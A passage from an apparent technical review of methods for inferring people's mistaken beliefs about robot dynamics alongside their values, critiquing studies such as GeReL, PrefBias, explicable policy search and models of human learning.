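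The order of the questions may have helped GeReL too. Participants answered questions about spills and wet robots just before they started rating, which may have made them pay more attention to both. Ratings from people who weren't asked these questions first might reveal less about their beliefs.

No participant judged both robots, and the five-point scale has no correct answer, so the study cannot show that any one person's belief was false. It shows only that the group averages were in the opposite order to the one the researchers had built in. This means that appearance may mislead people about what a robot can do, but the study does not measure how wrong they are.

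The priors also matter more with people than in the simulation. The six yes-or-no features in the coffee task allow 64 states, each with several actions, but each person gave about seven ratings. Most of the estimated beliefs must therefore come from the prior or the structure of the task. Gong and Zhang do not report GeReL's prior settings or how changing them affects the results. A simple check would be to start GeReL with a prior that made the humanoid less likely to spill and see whether seven ratings could overcome it.

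### From ratings to comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two runs than to rate one. Gong's PrefBias method adapts the joint learning of beliefs and values to pairwise comparisons and larger tasks. It uses two Bayesian neural networks, one for the reward and one for what the person thinks will happen next. Each connection has a mean and standard deviation instead of a single value, so the networks can start from a prior and represent uncertainty.

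The method by Christiano and colleagues scores a clip by its total reward. PrefBias also considers how probable the person thinks the events in the clip are. Leaving aside a term for the starting state, the score is

score(clip) = Σ [ r_H(s,a) + log T_H(s'|s,a) ], summing over the clip's steps

The scores then predict the person's choice by noisy rationality, with β = 1.

Suppose two clips have the same total reward. In one, the robot drives smoothly across ice, an outcome to which the person gave a probability of 0.05. In the other, it crosses sand, an outcome to which they gave a probability of 0.5. The person then prefers the sandy clip by odds of ten to one, or 91% of the time. To fit this preference, a method that ignores beliefs has to assign sand a reward about 2.3 higher than ice.

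This is a questionable model of how people judge clips, because it assumes they dislike even good surprises. Someone who sees the robot cross the ice safely might be impressed and prefer that clip. Marklund and Van Roy instead let beliefs affect only what the person expects after the clip ends. In their model, a mistaken belief about ice wouldn't count against a robot that has already crossed it, but would count against one that is about to drive onto it when the clip ends.

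The PrefBias formula also has an identification problem. If an action in a given state always has the same result, comparisons reveal only the sum of the action's reward and the logarithm of the believed probability of that result. The agent could explain a dislike of the icy route by a low reward for driving on ice or by a low believed probability of getting across, and no number of comparisons would show which is right. Random outcomes help, because the agent can then compare clips in which the same action led to different results. Without them, the agent's choice between the explanations depends on its prior.

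Gong tested the method on simulated people with false beliefs in five tasks. He compared it with PEBBLE, a method that learns from comparisons without accounting for people's beliefs, and with an "oracle" trained on the true reward.

| Task | What is true | What the simulated person believes | Result for PrefBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an icy or a sandy corridor | The robot can handle ice but may get stuck in sand | Ice makes the robot unpredictable, and sand is manageable | Matched the oracle |
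| Drive past a pit | The robot can safely drive close to the pit | The robot may fall in if it gets close | Matched the oracle |
| Lunar Lander | An invisible wind pushes the lander to the right | Only the engines move the lander | Fell short of the oracle, as did PEBBLE |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Random disturbances affect some moves | The robot moves reliably | Much better than PEBBLE, but with large variation |
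| Cheetah, a running robot | Random disturbances affect some moves | The robot moves reliably | Closer to the oracle than PEBBLE |

In both navigation tasks, PrefBias matched the oracle with 800 comparisons. In the task with two corridors, PEBBLE initially found a route about as good as the oracle's, but then got worse as it learned a reward that led it to avoid the ice. PrefBias generally took longer to learn because it had to train two networks.

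The navigation results depended heavily on the prior. Gong initialized the network for the person's beliefs either with random values or with the robot's own learned model of the true dynamics. The second prior led to more accurate estimates of both the belief and the reward, and the robot performed better. This prior treats the person's belief as an altered version of the true dynamics. That is reasonable for someone who is right about most things and wrong about ice, but it may pull the estimate too far towards the truth for someone who misunderstands the robot completely. The robot would then attribute the remaining disagreement to the person's values.

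The navigation results support Gong's conclusion that the method reaches near-oracle performance, but the Lunar Lander results do not. The tests used only simulated people, who chose according to their true reward and an invented belief, so the results provide little evidence about whether real people's beliefs affect their comparisons as the formula assumes.

### A prior that trusts the expert

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate reward and believed dynamics together from demonstrations in more complex tasks. Their prior has a setting, λ, for how accurate they assume the expert's beliefs are. The method maximises the average over the recorded steps of

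log π(a|s; r_H, T_H) + λ · log T_H(s'|s,a)

The first term favours combinations of reward and belief that explain the expert's actions. The second favours beliefs that predict what happened. Wei and colleagues include the second term because otherwise an agent could not tell whether an expert chose an action because its reward was high or because the expert was too optimistic about where it would lead. They say that this prior reduces the problem "to some extent".

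The first term is equally high for every combination of p and D that fits Ana's and Ben's choices. The prior hides this ambiguity, because any positive λ, however small, selects the p that best predicts the actual damage. With enough trips, this p is the true probability, so the method makes the same mistake as an agent that assumes Ana and Ben know it. A small λ lets the method infer false beliefs only where the person's actions contain evidence of them.

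Wei and colleagues mainly wanted policies that perform well with limited data, and their method outperformed leading methods in simulated robot-control tasks. They found that if the method assumes the expert's model is accurate, it plans for the worst in situations the demonstrations don't cover. In those situations, the estimated "belief" is a form of caution produced by the optimisation, and it need not resemble anything the expert thinks.

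### Letting the belief cancel out

An agent can also avoid estimating the belief precisely. Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One understood the grid, while the other thought it wrapped around at the edges. The agent learned the reward together with how promising each person found every square, and recovered the shared goal from both sets of choices.

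It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. That is a lot for a grid of 25 squares, and learning was even slower when the person's expectations about the future had more influence on their choices.

The remedy was to compare clips that end in the same square. The person expects the same future after both clips, so those expectations cancel out and the choice depends only on the reward within the clips. Learning was faster with these comparisons, especially when expectations strongly influenced choices. The agent learns less about the person's beliefs this way, but it may not need to know them. The method relies on people judging clips as Marklund and Van Roy assume. If people also mark clips down for unexpected events, as in PrefBias, matching the endings will not remove all of the influence of their beliefs.

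### Joint estimation in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work allows for several possible human beliefs. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre on the way. They may want to see these places, but don't mention them because they seem unavoidable. An agent that plans only for the stated goal would send the tourist by metro, and they would miss both.

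The agent starts with a set of transition models that the user might have in mind. In each one, it looks for "bottlenecks", states that every route to the goal passes through, and treats them as possible unstated goals. The bottlenecks depend only on which transitions the user considers possible, not on their probabilities, so even an infinite set of models reduces to a finite number of cases. If the agent can visit all the bottlenecks on one route, it takes that route without finding out which model the user has. Otherwise, it asks the user which bottlenecks matter. The method assumes that users recognise what they want when asked about a particular state, and it only detects unstated wishes that the user falsely believed every route to the goal would fulfil.

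*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with features that people overlook. A person demonstrates a task freely, then again after the robot asks them to attend to features they seemed to neglect. The method fits one reward to both sets of demonstrations, but assumes that the person's attention to the features differed between the sets. Changing the person's attention while their values stay the same helps to separate the two, much as the compensation payment did for Ana and Ben. A robot could similarly separate beliefs from values by explaining a fact about itself between two sets of demonstrations, provided the explanation changed only the person's beliefs.

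*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers the attentional biases of simulated drivers in real traffic scenes, but with a known reward. It lists inferring rewards and biases together as an extension. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the kind of inference used for the food trucks by proposing a model of someone's beliefs and goals and adjusting it until it explains their behaviour. Its examples concern beliefs about the current state, such as where something is, rather than beliefs about what actions do.

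*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit model of the person. Its training examples pair behaviour with the rewards behind it. If the people in the examples share a false belief, the method can learn to correct for that belief without representing it. But someone has to know the rewards in the training examples, perhaps by assigning goals to people as the Lunar Lander study did. The correction may also fail for users with different misconceptions.

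These methods have had little testing on people with false beliefs about dynamics. GeReL's user study had 24 participants, whereas the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning identified in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. For RLHF, Dandekar and colleagues leave algorithms that reduce the effect of incorrect beliefs to future work, and note that a full test with human labels would need far more comparisons than they collected.

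## The slippery road: learning what people expect without separating belief from value

Estimating belief and reward together takes a lot of feedback, and an agent doesn't always need both. A robot vacuum that only has to behave as its owner expects needs to predict that the owner expects it to enter the living room. It may not matter how much of that expectation comes from a belief about hardwood and how much from wanting the room clean. Gong and Zhang built explicable policy search on this idea. Their agent learns a surrogate reward, a single function that stands in for both belief and reward, and weighs it against the task reward r_A that the designer supplied.

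Researchers had already used human judgements to model expectations in worlds where every action has only one possible result. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) describes a model, fitted to human feedback, that scores a robot's plan by its distance from the plans people expect. In user studies with a simulated car and a delivery robot, plans chosen this way had higher explicability scores than optimal plans. Gong and Zhang extended the approach to random outcomes and continuous movement.

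### What "impractical" refers to

In the abstract of *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang say that querying a person's belief and reward directly is impractical. The reasons they give in the body of the paper are for a different claim, that an agent could learn both from human feedback but that this is also impractical. They write that belief and reward are tightly coupled in feedback, so the agent has to learn them jointly, and that joint learning has too many dimensions for real-world tasks.

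These objections apply to methods such as GeReL, which infer both belief and value from ratings. They don't apply to a question like "How likely is this car to stop in time on sleet?", because the answer concerns only a belief. An agent can also ask about just the few events that matter instead of all of T_H.

An earlier workshop abstract, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, makes the narrower claim that "directly learning" the belief and the reward is possible but largely inefficient and unnecessary. The later paper's abstract replaces "learning" with "querying", but the paper adds no argument about querying.

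Neither the paper nor Gong and Zhang's supplement compares the surrogate with asking people directly what they believe. Neither tests an agent that plans from people's stated beliefs or estimates how many questions that would take. Given their stated reasons, Gong and Zhang should also have compared the surrogate with a method that estimates belief and reward jointly. They had already published one, but the experiments don't include any. Their claim that the surrogate is "much easier to learn" therefore rests only on the derivation.

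### From expected behaviour to a surrogate reward

The agent has two objectives, the task reward and similarity to what the person expects:

maximise E[ Σ γ^t · r_A(s_t,a_t) ] − λ · KL( p_A(τ) ‖ p_H(τ) )

Here τ is a trajectory, a full sequence of states and actions. The agent produces it with probability p_A(τ), and the person expects it with probability p_H(τ). The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and λ sets how much a mismatch matters. Always choosing the most expected trajectory would not make the distributions match. If the person expects the robot to turn left 70% of the time, a robot that always turns left will eventually look odd.

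Each probability is a product over the steps of the run, with ρ(s₀) as the probability of the starting state:

p_A(τ) = ρ(s₀) · Π T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) · π(a_t|s_t)

p_H(τ) = ρ(s₀) · Π T_H(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) · π_H(a_t|s_t)

The expected policy π_H follows from the person's belief and reward model, on the assumption of noisy rationality. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the starting state cancels:

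−KL = E_A[ Σ ( log T_H + log π_H − log T − log π ) ]

The average E_A is over the agent's own runs. The agent knows its own policy π and can learn T from experience. Only the first two terms are hidden in the person's head, and they always appear added together. Gong and Zhang therefore propose learning the sum:

u_H = log T_H(s'|s,a) + log π_H(a|s)

The agent learns u_H by showing people two short segments of behaviour and asking which is more expected. It models their answers with the formula that Christiano and colleagues use for preferences, but replaces a segment's total reward with its total u_H.

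Suppose someone thinks the robot has a 0.9 chance of taking a sandy corridor and a 0.1 chance of taking an icy one. They also think it has a 0.9 chance of getting across the sand and a 0.3 chance of getting across the ice. A successful sandy crossing then has a surrogate reward of log(0.9 × 0.9) = −0.21, and a successful icy crossing has one of log(0.1 × 0.3) = −3.51. If the person sees one of each, the formula predicts that they will call the sandy crossing more expected 96% of the time.

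The agent then trains on a combined reward for each step:

r_A + λ · ( u_H + H_T + H_π )

H_T and H_π are entropies, which measure how unpredictable the next state and the agent's own action are. If we ignore these terms, an agent with λ = 2 in this example would give up as much as 6.6 units of task reward to cross the sand instead of the ice. It therefore crosses the sand, as people expect, if the sand only slows it down, but takes the ice if it would get stuck in the sand and lose far more reward.

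In the exact formula, the term H_T has no net effect wherever the person's belief is right, because the average of log T_H is then −H_T and the two cancel. In practice, Gong and Zhang rescale the learned surrogate, so the two may not cancel. On its own, H_T seems to reward the agent for seeking out unpredictable places, and they describe it that way. They reason that where chance decides most of the outcome, a difference between the agent's choices and the expected ones is less noticeable.

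More awkwardly, the score also gives credit for expected failures. If someone thinks a robot that drives close to a pit will probably fall in, then among runs that pass close to the pit, falling in is the more expected outcome. The agent can learn that surviving would be better only from the task reward.

### Is the surrogate unique and sufficient?

Gong and Zhang state as a proposition that exactly one surrogate reward reproduces the runs the person expects, and conclude that it contains the necessary and sufficient information for finding an explicable policy. In their proof, they set exp(Σ u_H) proportional to the expected probability of a run and take logarithms, so Σ u_H must equal Σ (log T_H + log π_H) plus a constant. Applying this to a one-step run gives u_H as log T_H + log π_H plus that constant. Summing u_H over a longer run would then add the constant once per step, but the equation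 includes it only once, so it must be zero.

The proof writes the surrogate as u_H(s,a), a function of only the state and action, but the expression it is supposed to equal also depends on the next state s'. If someone thinks that a robot on ice will slide with probability 0.8 and go straight with probability 0.2, they consider a clip of it sliding four times as likely as a clip of it going straight. But u_H(s,a) gives both clips the same score at that step because the state and action are the same. The step-by-step equation can hold only if the person thinks that all possible results of an action are equally likely, as when there is only one possible result.

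This is more than a notation error, because the network described in Gong and Zhang's supplement also takes only the state and the action as input. Every move in their navigation tasks has some random error, and in two of the four tasks, the person's mistaken belief is about how unpredictable the robot is near a pit.

Including s' repairs the proof in principle. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that if people compare every possible pair of segments and follow the formula exactly, their answers completely determine a reward that depends on s, a and s', except for transitions that can never happen. The agent needs the exact probability of each answer, so it would have to ask about each pair many times.

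The result also depends on which segments people see. Skalse and colleagues include comparisons between a single step and no step, which few people could judge. If all the segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change people's answers. It can still change what the agent does, because a bonus for every step encourages it to delay finishing, while a penalty encourages it to hurry. If people compare only complete runs from a starting state, many more reward functions fit their answers, including ones that differ by the potentials described earlier for Ana and Ben.

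Gong and Zhang acknowledge that a unique surrogate would require fitting it to all pairs of trajectories, which is infeasible. They instead normalise the learned values, which puts the surrogate on a convenient scale but does not rule out other functions that explain the available answers equally well.

Sufficiency is easier to defend. When the agent searches for a policy, it averages over what really happens after each action, so a single number for each state and action is enough. The right number is

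ū(s,a) = log π_H(a|s) + Σ T(s'|s,a) · log T_H(s'|s,a), summing over every next state s'

This version is much smaller. On a seven-by-seven grid with four actions, it has 196 values, while a surrogate that includes the next state s' has 9,604, as many as T_H itself. Leaving out s' therefore makes the surrogate practical. But ū contains the true dynamics T, so it is correct only while T stays the same, and the fitting procedure does not guarantee that the network will learn this average.

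The omission also discards information that could have separated belief from value. Suppose Ana puts the probability of rain damage on the open route at 0.5 and Ben puts it at 0.05. Each expects the robot to choose as they would, so both expect it to take the covered route 73% of the time. The agent shows them two runs on the open route, one ending in damage and one in safe arrival. Because the action is the same in both runs, log π_H cancels and only the belief remains. According to the formula, Ana picks each run half the time, and Ben picks the safe arrival 95% of the time.

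This works generally. With s' included, exp(u_H) is the product of T_H and π_H. Summing it over all next states gives π_H, and dividing it by π_H gives T_H. The agent could then use inverse reinforcement learning with the person's actual beliefs, leaving only the ambiguities that remain when beliefs are known. So people's judgements of what is expected can reveal much more about their beliefs than their choices of route. But the calculation relies on people answering in proportion to the probabilities. If Ben always picks the safe arrival because he thinks it more likely, the agent learns only that he puts the probability of damage below 0.5.

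### A pit, an icy road and a sandy road

Gong and Zhang tested their method on four simulated tasks in which a robot crosses a seven-by-seven area with continuous movement. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling into a pit and −1 for each step, with a small bonus for progress towards the goal. The simulated people had the same reward function as the designer and differed only in their beliefs.

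In the first two tasks, the person thinks the robot is likely to fall into the pit if it comes close, but it is actually equally steady everywhere. In the other two, the person thinks the robot slips on ice and copes well with sand. In fact, it handles ice well, but it easily gets stuck on sand in the third task and is only slower on sand in the fourth.

Soft actor-critic, the first of the three rival methods, trains on the task reward alone. The second applies Christiano and colleagues' method to the same "more expected" answers and ignores the task reward. The third, policy shaping, trains one policy on the task reward and another on the answers, then multiplies their action probabilities. Each cell below gives the average task return over 100 runs, then the explicability score.

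| Task | Explicable policy search | Task reward only | Human answers only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, first layout | 95.5 / 94.9 | 97.5 / 92.6 | 74.5 / 73.0 | 93.9 / 89.2 |
| Pit, second layout | 94.1 / 92.1 | 95.7 / 91.0 | 23.3 / 20.9 | 95.6 / 90.7 |
| Ice, or sand that traps the robot | 96.8 / 94.7 | 94.5 / 91.9 | −50.8 / −50.8 | −178.8 / −181.5 |
| Ice, or sand that slows the robot | 92.4 / 92.2 | 93.3 / 90.8 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 90.1 / 90.1 |

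In the pit tasks, the explicable agent took a detour that was neither the shortest route nor the one the person expected. It chose the ice over the sand only when the sand would have trapped it rather than just slowed it down. Policy shaping failed in the third task because its two policies disagreed. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying and rescaling produces 0.5 for each, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them.

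Gong and Zhang report that their method had the highest explicability score in every task, but the scores are hard to interpret. The paper defines explicability as a negative divergence, which cannot be greater than zero, yet most of the printed scores are close to 90. Each of the 16 scores is equal to or slightly below the task return printed beside it, so the scores may include the return.

If so, subtracting the return leaves the part that measures similarity to the person's expectations. The explicable agent then scores −0.7 and −2.0 in the pit tasks, better than every other agent. In the two tasks with ice and sand it scores −2.1 and −0.2, while the agent trained only on human answers scores −0.03 in both. That would make sense, since the latter agent has no other goal to balance against the person's expectations. Gong and Zhang don't explain why the scores are positive, so this reading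 is a guess, but the printed scores are not good evidence that their method is the most explicable.

The routes are more convincing, with some reservations. Gong and Zhang chose λ by hand for each task, between 2.0 and 2.8. According to the supplement, the agent acts as if it pursues only the task reward when λ is low and behaves as the person expects when λ is high, so the compromise is partly the researchers' choice. They also ran a useful check in which the simulated people had correct beliefs. The explicable agent then behaved like the one that pursues only the task reward, as it should.

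### Braking on a sleety day

Gong and Zhang ran their user study on a simulated motorway. The automated car follows another car in the same lane, and the car in front suddenly slows down. Braking works well on a dry road, but on a sleety road the car slides and changing lanes is safer. The researchers expected people to overestimate how well the car would brake, because they mostly remember driving in normal conditions.

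Gong and Zhang recruited 15 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train the agents, and one failed a check. The remaining 14 rated the importance of four features of driving from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.57 for distance to the car in front, 3.78 for lane following, 3.42 for average speed and 3.28 for speed relative to other cars. Gong and Zhang built the task reward r_A from these ratings, so the "engineered" reward in this study came from asking people directly what they valued.

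The researchers then showed participants how the car brakes in regular conditions. They asked participants to imagine that the day was now sleety and to choose which of several clips, showing more and less effective braking, best matched what they expected. Twelve of the 14 chose a clip in which the car slowed down effectively. Although participants chose between examples, this is very close to asking them directly what they believed. The car braked in every clip, so what participants wanted it to do did not affect their answer.

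The result depends on how the researchers set up the question. Participants had just seen the car brake well, which may have influenced what they expected next. They knew there was sleet but not how slippery it made the road. Their expectation was false in this simulator, though it might be reasonable for a real car with good tyres.

Participants then compared pairs of driving segments. The paper says the agent asks which segment is more expected, but the supplement says participants selected their "preferred behavior". These questions can have different answers, since a nervous passenger may expect a car to brake late without wanting it to. The supplement also says the researchers collected this feedback for regular conditions, although they tested the agents on sleet. That is defensible if people expect the same behaviour in both conditions, as the answers about braking suggest.

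Eleven new participants who gave valid responses then rated the behaviour of three agents from 1 to 10, knowing that the road was sleety.

| Agent | What the car does | Average rating | Standard deviation | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable policy search | Brakes, then changes lanes | 7.6 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Human answers only | Brakes and stays in its lane, coming dangerously close | 5.9 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
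| Task reward only | Changes lanes at once | 5.0 | 2.3 | 11.9 |

Gong and Zhang report a significant difference between the agents, F(2,30) = 3.665, p = 0.037. They used a one-way analysis of variance, which assumes that the 33 ratings are independent, but each of the 11 participants rated all three agents. The appropriate test is a repeated-measures one, which accounts for some participants being more generous raters than others. It could give a stronger or weaker result, depending on how consistent the raters were.

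The reported test also shows only that the three averages are unlikely to be equal. If we again treat the ratings as independent, the printed averages and standard deviations give p ≈ 0.02 for the gap between the explicable agent and the one that changes lanes at once, and p ≈ 0.10 for the gap between the explicable agent and the one that only brakes. The study is weak evidence that people prefer the compromise to the behaviour learned from human answers alone. If they do, what people expect is not quite what they like, because the agent trained only on their answers should have been the most expected of the three.

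The importance ratings did not predict how people judged the agents. Under the reward built from those ratings, changing lanes immediately was best, but participants rated it lowest. Gong and Zhang take this as further evidence that people had a false belief about braking. Someone who cares most about distance and thinks the brakes work on sleet would favour braking.

Other explanations are possible. Different people rated the features and the agents. Distance scored 4.57 and speed 3.42, which shows that distance matters more, but not how much speed someone would give up for an extra metre of distance. People may also dislike sudden lane changes for reasons that none of the four features captures, such as discomfort.

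The researchers asked people about both their values and a belief, and they explain the ratings by combining the two answers. The stated values alone gave the wrong prediction, so the study seems to count against asking only about values, not against direct querying in general. The researchers did not test whether an agent that planned from both answers would have braked and then changed lanes. Whether people generally answer such questions reliably is a question for research on self-report.

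### What the agent gives up by fusing the two

An agent with only a surrogate that leaves out the next state cannot tell which part of a user's expectation to correct. At the true damage probability of 0.1, Ben's average surrogate reward is −1.66 for the open route and −0.31 for the covered one. A user who knows the true probability and expects the open route 26% of the time has the same average rewards. Telling Ben about the test results would change what he expects, but the other user would learn nothing new from them.

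Gong and Zhang accept that their agent will sometimes override what people want, and say that real use would require an interface that explains why. The explanation would have to depend on whether the person's expectation comes from a belief or a value. If an owner expects the robot to avoid ice because they think it will slip, they need to be told that it won't, but if they are worried about scratches on the floor, they need to be told that the robot has put something else first. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) combines explaining the agent's behavior and conforming to the person's expectations in one framework, which requires some model of what the person believes.

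The surrogate may also fail when the task changes. One of its terms, log π_H, is the log of how likely the person thinks each action is, given the current goal. If the robot has to go to a different corner, this term still favours moves towards the old one. In the Lunar Lander study, by contrast, Reddy and colleagues estimated the belief on its own, so they could reuse the fitted physics for any landing site.

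Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar problem with rewards learned from demonstrations. A simple version of their method learns the logarithm of the expert's policy as the reward. They call such a reward "entangled", because its value for each action depends on what the expert would have done in the training environment. They prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that leads to the best behaviour under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

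In one of their experiments, the agent learned to reach a target by going round the left side of a wall. The researchers then moved the wall to block the left side. Agents with rewards that depended on both state and action kept trying the old path, while an agent with a reward that depended only on the state consistently found the new one. In another experiment, they disabled two front legs of a simulated four-legged robot. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward and −59 when using a policy copied from the intact robot.

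Fu and colleagues assumed experts who knew the dynamics, so they did not test surrogates for human expectations. But the surrogate in explicable policy search contains the logarithm of a policy by definition, and it cannot be reduced to a function of the state. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) likewise report in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* that classical inverse reinforcement learning recovers rewards tied to the training dynamics, and they try to remove information about the dynamics from the representation the reward uses. A surrogate reward has to keep that information, because part of its purpose is to convey what the person believes about the dynamics.

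The same difficulty arises when the person learns something. Suppose an owner watches the robot cross ice safely and stops worrying about ice. An agent with a separate estimate of T_H can change the entry for ice and recompute what the owner now expects everywhere. An agent with only the surrogate has to collect new comparisons, even for ice-free places that the owner now expects the robot to pass through to reach an icy short cut. Gong and Zhang assume that watching the agent doesn't easily change the person's mistaken belief. They consider this reasonable for stubborn biases, but not for people who only lack information.

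For an agent that does one task for one person with settled beliefs, these drawbacks may be small, and learning the surrogate is a sensible way to save effort. Later work on mismatched expectations still keeps separate estimates as an option, though. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) considers starting with a model of the person, learned by methods like GeReL or inverse soft Q-learning, and using it to work out what they expected when they specified a reward.

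### Putting limits on conformity

With a large enough λ, an explicable agent will do what the person expects even when it is dangerous. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, addressed this by adding a safety bound. Their algorithms need to know the person's model in advance and search through policies one by one, which is impossible with continuous movement. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, combined safety limits with the surrogate reward:

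maximise the expected total of u_H

subject to: expected task return ≥ d₀, and expected cost of hazard i ≤ d_i for every hazard i

The agent calculates all of these under the true dynamics. In place of λ, the designer sets the lowest acceptable task return and the highest acceptable cost of each hazard. These limits are easier to choose because they are in the units of the task. They also prevent the agent from compensating for failure at the task by being very predictable, which a weighted sum allows.

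Hanni and colleagues drop the two entropy terms, which would have needed their own weights. As a result, the agent aims for the most expected run it can produce instead of matching the whole range of behaviour the person expects. If someone expects the left corridor 60% of the time and the right one 40%, this agent always goes left when both are equally safe and efficient.

The agent learns by constrained policy optimisation, which changes the policy in small steps and predicts whether each step will break a limit. If a step breaks one despite the prediction, the next step reduces the violation without regard to expectations. The original method handles one constraint, and Hanni and colleagues derived a solution for two, one on the task return and one on a single hazard.

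They tested the agent in two simulated tasks, with eight training runs for each method, and on a robot arm:

| Task | What the user expects | Following the user's expectations | With both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal past boxes and hazardous areas | The robot keeps away from the boxes, which look fragile, and can cross the hazardous areas | Avoids the boxes but enters the hazardous areas | Avoids both |
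| Drive to a goal past moving obstacles and two buttons | The robot presses both buttons first | Presses both buttons, with a long detour | Presses only the nearer button |
| Pass a cup across a table | The arm puts the cup near the user | Tips over a glass that is in the way | Gently pushes the glass aside, then puts the cup near the user |

In the first task, the agents without safety limits entered the hazardous areas more often, including explicable policy search with λ = 2, the value that worked best. This shows that the limit works, but it is unsurprising because the other agents had not been told to avoid those areas. The second task is a better test because every version had the limit on collisions. Replacing the limit on task return with a weighted sum made the robot wander on its way to the nearer button. On the table, a weighted sum led the arm to pick up the glass and put it down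 elsewhere, which met the user's expectation but took more movements than a push.

The safety limits hold only on average, so a single run can still break them. Hanni and colleagues note that some combinations of limits may be impossible to satisfy. The limits also cover only hazards a designer has thought of. The agent drives around the hazardous area but does not represent its user's belief that the area is safe.

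None of these experiments involved learning a surrogate from people. Hanni and colleagues assumed the agent already had one, and in the button task they obtained it by removing the penalty for moving away from the goal from the task reward. They leave a study with human participants to future work, so the main evidence from people for the surrogate reward is still the driving study, which collected answers from 14 people and ratings from 11.

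## Beliefs that change, and what the agent does about them

People learn from watching and operating a machine, but the methods described so far treat their beliefs about the dynamics as fixed. Suppose Ana thinks rain damages the parcel robot on half its trips in the open. She then watches 20 such trips, and rain damages it on two. If she gives her original guess the weight of four earlier trips, her estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Her expected loss in the open falls from 6 to 2, and she now takes the covered route 5% of the time instead of 73%. An agent that still assumes her estimate is 0.5 mistakes this change in her beliefs for a change in her values. It divides 2 by 0.5 and concludes that her loss from damage would be 4, when it would still be 12.

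What Ana learns also depends on the agent's actions. If it had kept the robot under cover, as she expected, she would have seen no trips in the open and would still think the probability was 0.5.

### Learning how people learn

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat the person's belief as a state that changes with experience, much as a robot's position changes with its movements. They call it the internal model and write it as a list of numbers, θ, which can describe the robot's physics, a preferred goal or preferences about how to do a task. It evolves according to

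θ_{t+1} = f_L(θ_0, x_0 … x_{t+1}, u_0 … u_t)

where the x's are the states the person has seen, the u's are their actions, and f_L is the rule by which they learn. Cognitive scientists often assume that this rule is close to Bayes' rule, but people deviate from it in many ways. Tian and colleagues therefore learn f_L from data with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models.

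Nobody can record θ directly, so the training is indirect:

1. The network predicts θ at each moment of a recorded session in which someone is getting used to a robot.
2. The method calculates how probable the person's next action would be if they planned with that θ and were noisily rational.
3. It adjusts the network to make the recorded actions more probable.

The second step would normally mean solving a new planning problem at every moment, because θ keeps changing. Tian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action (Ax + Bu) and that the reward is quadratic. Control engineers have a standard, differentiable solution for such problems, so the network can be trained through it. However, these assumptions limit which beliefs the method can represent. For example, a single linear rule can't describe a vacuum that drives normally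 on carpet but sticks on hardwood.

The method also assumes that people act on their current best guess and never experiment, so it would misinterpret someone who moves the joystick just to see what happens.

### A robot that exaggerates its own faults

With f_L in hand, the agent can plan its effect on the person as well as on the world. Tian and colleagues tested this in shared control, where the robot carries out the average of the person's command u_H and its own. To make the agent teach, they gave it the reward

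−‖θ − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

where θ* is the true physics and u is the command the robot carries out. The first term penalises errors in the person's belief, and the second penalises interference.

Exaggerating an effect can be the best way to teach it. Suppose a robot arm drifts 1 cm sideways with every movement, and its operator, who at first expects no drift, adjusts their expectation by a fifth of the error after each movement. Without help, they need 16 movements to come within 0.03 cm of the true drift. If the robot doubles the drift, they need only three. The robot must then stop exaggerating, or the operator will come to expect 2 cm, so it needs a good model of how they learn.

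Tian and colleagues simulated people controlling a lander's tilt or an arm with a faulty motor. Some learned gradually from each error, while others ignored small errors. The agent corrected their beliefs much faster than they learned alone, and about as fast as an agent that knew the true learning rule. It also stopped intervening once the belief was accurate, except with the arm operator who ignored small errors. That operator would have stopped learning without continued exaggeration.

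In the user study, 12 people provided the training data by learning to control a real robot arm unaided. Ten others then steered the arm through four points on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam. The researchers programmed the arm to drift in one of two directions, and each participant used one version with teaching and the other without, for about three minutes each. With teaching, participants' commands were closer to the best ones for the arm's true dynamics (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). But participants did not feel they performed better (p = 0.689) or understood the arm's physics better (p = 0.299).

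Better commands are only indirect evidence of better beliefs. The robot contributed half of every command in the teaching condition, and Tian and colleagues report no later test in which participants controlled the arm alone. Someone who sees the arm swing far off course may steer back more firmly without expecting the drift next time. Learning should also have made the benefit larger in the second half of the session than in the first, but the evidence for any change was weak (p = 0.098). The learning rule was an average over 12 people, so the study cannot show whether the method can track an individual's learning.

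### Keeping up with a watcher's expectations

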